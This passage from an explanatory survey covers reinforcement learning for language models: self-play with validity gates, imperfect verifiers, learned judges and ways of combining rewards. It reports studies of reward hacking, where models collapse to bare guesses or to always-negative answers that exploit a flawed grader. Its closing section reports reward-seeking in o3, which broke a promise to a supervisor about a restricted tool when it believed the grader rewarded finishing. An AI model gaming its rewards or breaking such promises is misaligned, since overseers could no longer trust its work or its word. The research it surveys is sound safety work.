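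They also varied the rewards. The solver's reward depended either on matching the true output or on agreement, the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The problem-setter's reward rose with the solver's failure rate. They measured failure against either the true output or the output the problem-setter had claimed.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression in this language has exactly one output, which is a whole number. These were the accuracies on test problems:

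| Gate | Problem-setter's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
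| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every gated run learned and every ungated run collapsed. Pu and colleagues found the same difference when they tested the models on predicting inputs and writing code.

The third gated run is the most surprising because neither reward used a true output. The gate used the interpreter only to ensure that each question had a definite answer. Accuracy still rose to 0.67, so the solver's most common answers must often have been right, and those correct answers had to come from what the model could already do.

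### Why true outputs were not enough

Without the gate, the problem-setter wrote Python programs whose output could change from run to run, for example because it depended on the order in which Python stored a set. A program that returns the first item of a set of words can give a different word each time. A solver may trace this program correctly and still be marked wrong, or make a mistake and be marked right. As such programs filled the pool, the reward stopped carrying useful information.

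This explains why the solver stopped learning but doesn't fully explain why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero. It may have learned a kind of answer that suited broken programs but was wrong for working ones.

Programs in the small language cannot be ambiguous, so true outputs remained meaningful even without the gate. Those two runs did not collapse or clearly improve. The test had only 150 questions, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points. This makes the fall to 0.18 clear, but the gated runs' gains of 7 to 10 points are weaker evidence.

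Without the gate, agreement rewards failed in both languages because the solver's attempts can converge on the same wrong answer, as with majority votes. In Python, the gap between reward and accuracy reached about 1, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps.

The collapse was faster when the problem-setter's reward used true outputs, which Pu and colleagues call the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They think that such a problem-setter writes more clearly structured programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree. Since the solver is rewarded for agreement whether or not the answer is right, better problems let it settle on a shared wrong answer sooner. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards worked well.

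The speed of the collapse fits this explanation but does not prove it. In the small language, the run with the better-grounded problem-setter ended with higher accuracy (0.38 compared with 0.18).

### Letting some failed programs through

Pu and colleagues then had the gate admit a random share of the programs that failed its check. Both roles used rewards that needed no true outputs. When the gate admitted 5 per cent of the failed programs, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when the gate admitted 20 per cent, but fell to 0.004 at 40 per cent.

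A broader average, which included other kinds of task, hid the collapse because it did not fall below its starting level of 0.313 until the leak reached 70 per cent. But training with a strict gate raised this average to 0.619, while with a 40 per cent leak it reached only 0.329, so nearly all the benefit of training had already been lost.

Even with a fixed leak, the share of bad problems in the pool rises as the problem-setter gets worse. If the problem-setter writes 60 working programs and 40 failing ones, a 5 per cent leak admits two of the failures, which make up about 3 per cent of the pool. If it writes 10 working programs and 90 failing ones, the same leak makes about 31 per cent of the pool bad. Training on that pool can make the problem-setter even worse.

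Studies with fixed problems lack this feedback and report that training tolerates more checking errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that learning becomes harmful only when a checker passes wrong answers more often than right ones. According to Pu and colleagues, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that training can withstand errors in up to 15 per cent of labels with little loss. Those experiments redraw the errors each time a problem comes up, so the errors tend to average out.

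Persistent errors could be worse, because the same wrong program passes every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined this using programming problems whose tests miss some mistakes. Models improved whether or not the tests had been repaired. The amount of reward given to wrong programs stayed flat during training, so in that experiment, at least, the models did not learn to exploit the gaps.

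Pu and colleagues conclude that self-play needs a much stricter check than theory for fixed tasks predicts. The comparison is loose because *Rate or Fate?* concerns errors in marking answers, while their leak concerns which questions enter the pool.

They also opened a 5 per cent leak after 150 steps of strict training, to see whether a more stable model would withstand it. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. Yet the same leak had barely reduced accuracy when present from the start. Chance differences between runs may therefore be large, and the exact thresholds are uncertain.

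### How far the gate result extends

The claim that a strict gate is enough rests on one small model, two output-prediction tasks and runs of at most 700 steps. Other experiments suggest that it will not hold everywhere. Shafayat and colleagues used competition problems that all had definite answers and so would have passed an equivalent gate, but agreement rewards still led to collapse. Pu and colleagues gave the solver only eight problems per step, or at most 5,600 in a run, and longer training might also have led to collapse.

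A gate is also harder to build for other kinds of problem. Running a program twice is a good test of whether it has a definite output, but an interpreter can't check whether a word problem leaves out a fact or whether a history question has two defensible answers. A model would have to judge that, so the gate would miss the same flaws the model misses.

Even a perfect gate can only reject problems, not supply new ones. Late in training under the strict gate, fewer than 1 per cent of proposals entered the pool. In the run that used true outputs for both rewards, the model learned quickly from new problems for about 160 steps, more slowly from repeated ones until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

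### Growing problems from a verified pool

*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) starts from outside problems and has the model write variations on them. Each problem is a *specification*, a formal statement of what a program must do. The model writes a program for it, and a tool called Verus checks whether the program provably meets the specification.

A new specification joins the pool only if it differs enough from the existing ones and at least one of the model's eight solutions passes Verus. The problem-setter earns a reward only when exactly one of the eight passes, which favours problems the model can barely solve. The original specifications stay in the pool permanently.

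Verus guarantees that a program meets its specification, but it doesn't check whether the specification is useful. For example, almost any program would satisfy a specification that only requires the result to be a number. Yang uses separate rules to reject such specifications.

The 3-billion-parameter starting model solved 0.4 per cent of one set of Verus problems. Preliminary training on verified solutions raised this to 26.6 per cent, and self-play raised it to 81.5 per cent. The test specifications were among the starting problems, though the model learned from Verus's results rather than from supplied answers. When Yang started from one set of problems and tested on two others, accuracy rose from 8.8 to 36.2 per cent on one and from 6.2 to 17.2 per cent on the other.

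Two other runs collapsed. In one, only the problem-setting role trained, and its problems became either trivial or unsolvable. The other based all its new problems on the original specifications, and its accuracy reached 51.3 per cent at step 400 but fell to 12 per cent by step 1,999. Trusted starting problems are therefore not enough by themselves to prevent collapse. The successful run also based its proposals on the original specifications, but used a different reward for the problem-setter and a different rule for choosing among them. Yang ran each version only once, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

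### Self-made tasks without an outside checker

No program like Verus or a Python interpreter can check the answers to most chatbot requests. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses hints instead. One model writes a question and a hint, and a second model answers the question with and without the hint. The second model then trains to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, so that it can eventually answer as well without one.

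The question-writer's reward measures how much the hint changes the other model's view of its own unaided answer:

δ = average over tokens of [log p(token without hint) − log p(token with hint)]

If the hint lowers the probability of every token from 0.5 to 0.4, δ is 0.22. A large δ is meant to show that the question was hard and the hint useful. Penalties discourage long hints and repeated questions. The system trains the answering model only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because very large changes can make training unstable.

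The reported gains include 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.2 points, or about one and a half problems, on a 2025 mathematics competition.

Nothing in the loop checks that a hint is true. If the question asks for the capital of Australia and the hint says Sydney, the correct answer, Canberra, becomes much less likely and δ is high. The filter may remove that pair, but a subtler mistake could pass. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method gets close to the best policy, provided the questions are varied enough and the hinted answers are usually better. An outside checker would have to establish the second condition. The method also uses a frozen reference model, but replaces it every round, so it is not a lasting anchor.

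### Checkers that do hidden harm

A checker that works well on one task may give harmful rewards on another. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026), frozen Gemini models scored four answers that a smaller model gave to each question about an image. DPO then trained the smaller model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The questions came from existing tests, but the Gemini models supplied the entire training signal.

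On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 points on new ones. On MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, Lin tried six combinations of learner and checker. On average, accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 points on new ones, so the method would have seemed to work if judged only on the training questions.

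The harm could arise because the checker ranks answers wrongly or because lessons from the training questions don't apply to new ones. To separate the two, Lin also trained on correctly ranked pairs, which raised accuracy by 6.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 on new ones. Most of the apparent progress on MMMU would therefore not have carried over to new questions even with a perfect checker, and the checker's mistakes turned the small gain into a loss.

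A reversed pair, in which the checker prefers a wrong answer to a right one, pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction at the start of DPO training. If a share ρ of otherwise identical pairs is reversed, the average update shrinks to

(1 − 2ρ) × the correct update

With 12 per cent reversed, 76 per cent of the correct update remains. Mistakes that follow a pattern can do more damage.

Lin remedies this by keeping a pair only if the checker is highly confident in the preferred answer. In one combination, this cut reversals from 12.0 to 4.6 per cent. Across all six combinations, scores on new MMMU questions fell by an average of 1.4 points after unfiltered training and rose by an average of 1.0 after filtered training. The test had only 200 questions, so these averages are imprecise, but filtered training did better in every combination.

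Harm can be harder to spot when the checker is also the learner. Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, train one vision-language model to introduce a small error into a correct image caption, judge the altered caption, repair it and judge it again. The original captions come from outside, but the rewards depend on the model's own judgments. The internal pass rate, which reflects how often the model accepts its repairs, rose throughout training:

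| Training step | Internal pass rate | Average on detailed caption tests | Average on broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 83.2 | 58.8 |
| 450 | 46.3% | 86.0 | 60.4 |
| 600 | 56.6% | 86.5 | 60.2 |
| 750 | 63.3% | 86.9 | 61.0 |

Between steps 450 and 600, the pass rate rose by ten points while the broader average fell by a quarter of a point, so the pass rate alone would not have revealed the drop. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, and the average later recovered.

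An audit using labels from outside the loop suggests that most of the improvement was real. The share of attempts in which the error, both judgments and the repair were all sound rose from 40.8 to 64.2 per cent. However, the model's average score across three training runs fell by two points on ViVerBench, another test of visual checking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a shared checker can reinforce its own mistakes in reading images.

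## Training with a trusted reward alongside a learned judge

Many tasks are only partly checkable. A program can compare the final number in a mathematics solution with an answer key, but it can't check whether the explanation is clear. One common design uses a fixed check to score the checkable parts and a learned judge to score the rest. This is close to Samuel's design for checkers.

### Adding a judge's score to a check

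The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

R = R_check + a × R_judge

Here R_check is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, R_judge lies between 0 and 1, and a is the weight on the judge. Suppose the judge gives 0.2 to a right but clumsy answer and 0.9 to a wrong but polished one.

| a | Reward for the right, clumsy answer | Reward for the wrong, polished answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.45 |
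| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The wrong answer outscores the right one once a exceeds about 1.43. Sutton and Barto objected that Samuel's adjustable terms could cancel his fixed one, but here the designer can prevent that for any single pair of answers by keeping a below 1, so that no wrong answer can outscore a right one.

That isn't enough on hard problems, where careful attempts usually fail. Suppose careful attempts are right one time in ten and always get 0.2 from the judge. Their average reward is 0.1 + 0.2a, while polished guesses that are always wrong get 0.9a. Guessing gets more reward when a exceeds about 0.14, and this limit falls further as problems get harder.

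GRPO can make even a tiny weight on the judge's score unsafe. When every attempt at a problem fails the check, only the judge's scores differ, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.001 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

A *gate* avoids both problems by counting the judge's score only when the answer passes the check:

R = R_check × (1 + λ × R_judge) / (1 + λ)

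With λ = 1, the right but clumsy answer earns 0.6, a right answer with full marks from the judge earns 1, and every wrong answer earns 0. Damani and colleagues' discriminator reward has a similar form.

A model trained on the answer key alone learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tried a compromise in which a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns up to 0.5, depending on how many steps come before the first error that a judge detects. After training this way on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed, a small model scored 75.7 per cent on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.3 per cent after training on the answer key alone. The difference is well within the noise.

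### Correctness lost to an easier reward

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses how training selects between a careful strategy and an easy one. In one example, the careful strategy is right 91 per cent of the time and earns a second reward, such as one for brevity, 10 per cent of the time. The easy strategy is right only 10 per cent of the time but always earns the second reward.

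With equal weights, the careful strategy earns 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01 on average and the easy one earns 0.10 + 1 = 1.10. Li and colleagues prove that the average GRPO update then leads to the easy strategy from any starting point. In their calculation, the careful strategy began nine times as likely as the easy one and became more likely at first, but the updates still led to the easy one. With a gate and λ = 1, the careful strategy averages 0.505 and the easy one 0.10, and the average update leads to the careful strategy.

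They found the same pattern in language models trained on mathematics problems. One second reward went to solutions shorter than 200 tokens. Another went to any negative final answer, imitating a flaw in a grader. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, where "solved" means that at least one of four attempts was right:

| Reward | Solved, with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Solved, with negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
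|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| 90% correctness, 10% second reward | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Reward only if both succeed | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% | 76.1% |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

The nine-token answers were bare guesses. Lowering the weight of the second reward to 10 per cent prevented the collapse into negative answers in this model, but not in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which gave almost only negative answers at every weight tested.

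Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short also failed. Wrong answers earned nothing, but neither did correct long solutions, so a short guess became the easiest way to get any reward. The gate works because it makes the brevity reward depend on correctness but still rewards correct answers of any length.

The gate lowered accuracy by about five points in the brevity test and made solutions 44 per cent shorter than training on correctness alone. In a programming test with a second reward for speed, Qwen3-4B solved 59.5 per cent of problems when trained with the gate, 59.3 per cent with correctness alone and 35.0 per cent with an equally weighted sum of the two rewards. Llama models and a larger Qwen model gave similar results on mathematics.

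These second rewards were all simple rules, so the experiments show the danger of combining rewards but don't test a learned judge. A judge that changes during training could add other problems.

### Choosing the anchor

A designer usually knows which reward is the trusted one. Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose when this isn't clear, which they call *trust-anchored gating*:

1. Train a separate copy of the original model on each reward alone for 300 steps.
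2. Have each copy answer 256 new prompts, and measure its KL divergence from the original model per token.
3. Choose the reward whose copy has moved least as the anchor.
4. Discard the copies and train the original model with the other rewards gated on that anchor.

The idea is that an easily exploited reward pushes a model towards behaviour it almost never showed before, such as giving the same answer to every problem. The measurement averages over the trained copy's outputs because they contain the new behaviour, which the original model's outputs would mostly miss. On Qwen3-4B, averaging over the original model's outputs wrongly favoured brevity over correctness. Dividing by the number of tokens also matters, because a copy trained for brevity may write only nine tokens.

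The method selected correctness in every test. Copies trained on the second reward moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness.

But low drift doesn't guarantee that a reward agrees with the true goal, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A reward for answering in English would hardly change a model that already does so, so the method could choose it over a reward for correctness. Samuel chose his fixed term because of what it meant in checkers, and the drift test can't replace that kind of judgment.

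### Checking each criterion separately

Gates can also apply within a rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images. They mark each rubric criterion as essential or additional. An answer earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so extra detail can't make up for a serious mistake.

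They use a fixed check wherever possible. If a criterion requires a particular time, for example, a language model extracts the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't shown the correct time, so it can't copy that time by mistake. A judge scores the criteria that no program can check. It isn't shown the image, because it might then give credit for something the answer never mentions.

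Across three sets of training data, this raised the average score on 15 tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training with final-answer checks alone. Yu and colleagues used those same tests to choose the best saved version of each model, so both methods' absolute scores are probably a little high.

### Kimi K2's critic

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a different way to combine checks with self-judgment. The model has a trillion parameters and acts as its own judge, or critic, on open-ended tasks such as creative writing:

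1. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to judge from sets of preference data.
2. It writes several answers to an open-ended prompt.
3. As critic, it compares the answers in pairs against rubrics and ranks them.
4. Reinforcement learning uses these rankings as rewards.
5. Meanwhile, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, and the results continually retrain the critic.

Some rubrics describe general qualities, such as clarity and an objective tone. Others block known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the answer is good. People write further rubrics for particular kinds of task. Unless the developers make a rubric mandatory, the critic may weigh it against the model's own preferences.

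Training also penalises the policy for moving away from the version that wrote the current batch of answers, which is not a permanent reference.

Unlike in a weighted sum, the fixed checks and the critic score different tasks. An essay's reward comes from the critic, apart from a penalty for exceeding a length limit. Answer keys and program tests affect that reward only by changing how the critic judges. The anchor therefore works for essays only if learning to recognise correct mathematics or working code also improves the critic's judgment of writing.

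### Whether judging skill carries over

The Kimi Team asserts that this transfer happens but reports no comparison with a critic that was not retrained. Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 user votes. The ranking shows that the whole training process produced answers people liked, but not what the critic's retraining contributed.

The team also admits that its rubrics may favour confident answers, because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong". Mathematics problems with a single right answer are unlikely to correct this bias, since the critic learns little from them about when a person would want a cautious answer.

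Some evidence does suggest that judging skills can transfer. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model became slightly better at judging without any new examples of judging. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge that had learned to make general decisions, not to score answers. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, froze it, and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics without an answer key:

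| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.9% |
| Judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is a useful control because some Qwen models improve under almost any reward. Here the random reward made little difference, so the judge's scores caused most of the gain.

The judge was less reliable on the 1,758 harder problems. On average, it gave answers a 28 per cent chance of being right, but only 17 per cent were. Training with it on those problems still raised accuracy on MATH500, but only to 74.1 per cent. If a judge's confidence is reliable on ordinary mathematics but not on hard mathematics, there is little reason to assume that it is reliable on essays.

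Similarly, Lin's checkers helped with visual mathematics but not with broader academic questions, and the gains from Khursheed and colleagues' rewards for following a constitution did not carry over to disguised requests.

Yu and colleagues depend less on transfer because they train their judge directly on both checkable and uncheckable criteria. Several leading models score sample answers, and the judge earns rewards for matching their median scores. Measured against these medians, it reached 95 per cent accuracy on new examples, but it can learn any mistakes those models share.

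None of these experiments compares how well critics trained with and without checkable tasks match people's judgments of open-ended writing. Developers have continued to use similar judges anyway. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers using a rubric, and Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament. Neither developer reports whether the judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

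### Refreshing a critic at intervals

*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies both a check and a self-critic to every answer. The model answers multiple-choice questions about recordings and explains its reasoning. It writes eight answers to each question, and a frozen copy of the model compares their reasoning in pairs. Each answer's score is its average over seven comparisons, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. An answer with four wins, two ties and one loss gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

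The total reward is this score plus 1 point for the right answer and 1 for the correct format, so a wrong answer in the correct format can at best tie with a right one. Fan and colleagues also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the critic's weight still matters when every answer is wrong.

Like a target network, the critic stays fixed for 200 steps. The current model then replaces it, but only if the model answers a batch of training questions at least as accurately as the old critic. Each replacement therefore depends on a check against the answer key, which tests how well the new critic answers questions but not how well it judges reasoning.

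Fan and colleagues varied the design and tested each version on 1,000 questions from MMAU, a set of audio questions separate from the training data:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 74.6% |
| Frozen outside judge | 75.1% |
| Critic refreshed every 50 steps | 74.6% |
| Critic refreshed every 100 steps | 75.6% |
| Critic refreshed every 200 steps | 76.1% |
| Critic refreshed every 500 steps | 76.0% |
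| Critic refreshed every 1,000 steps | 75.1% |
| Refreshed critic, comparing answers with fixed examples | 74.9% |

This pattern is weak evidence that frequent changes make the reward unstable and rare ones leave the critic out of date. The best and worst versions differ by only 15 questions, each version had one training run, and Fan and colleagues chose the 200-step interval using this same test. On the other three tests, which are better evidence for self-critique, the default version beat the outcome reward alone by 0.4, 1.4 and 3.1 points.

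All of these runs kept the outcome reward, so they don't show whether the critic would have drifted without it. There is also little evidence about the critic itself. Three people agreed with its verdicts, but on only four examples.

The critic can listen to the recording, so it can reject an explanation based on a sound that isn't there. The recording is fixed, but the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the answers, so it may misinterpret the same sounds that model does.

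### Policies that follow the grader

A gate is only as reliable as its check. If a program passes because the tests miss a bug, it also receives the judge's reward for style. A gate would also have rewarded the cheating in Damani and colleagues' puzzles.

Even a perfect check rewards a model's behavior regardless of its motive. A model may complete a task because the user asked, or because it has learned to do whatever the grader rewards. Both kinds of model earn full marks as long as the grader rewards what the user wants, but they behave differently when the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

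Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. Working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, they measured it by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One set of documents describes a grader that prefers some feature f and a user or developer that prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the preferences. The measure is

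grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

Suppose f is a compact way of writing loops. If the first copy uses it in 80 per cent of programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points. If the documents only made the feature more familiar, both copies would use it more and the gap would stay near zero.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. On questions of coding style, the gap tended to grow during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

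A test of honesty gave a starker result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The researchers' full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
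| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

The measure also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on coding style rose from 33 to 86 points after the model was trained to exploit rewards.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general. In the earlier version, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The study did not compare fixed checks with learned judges, so it can't show which encourages reward-seeking more.

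Adding more checks may not remove reward-seeking. A policy that correctly predicts every check earns full reward, so training does not penalise it. In a system like Kimi K2's, such a policy would aim for correct results where a program checks them and try to satisfy the critic everywhere else. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing saved versions for reward-seeking during training, not only after release.
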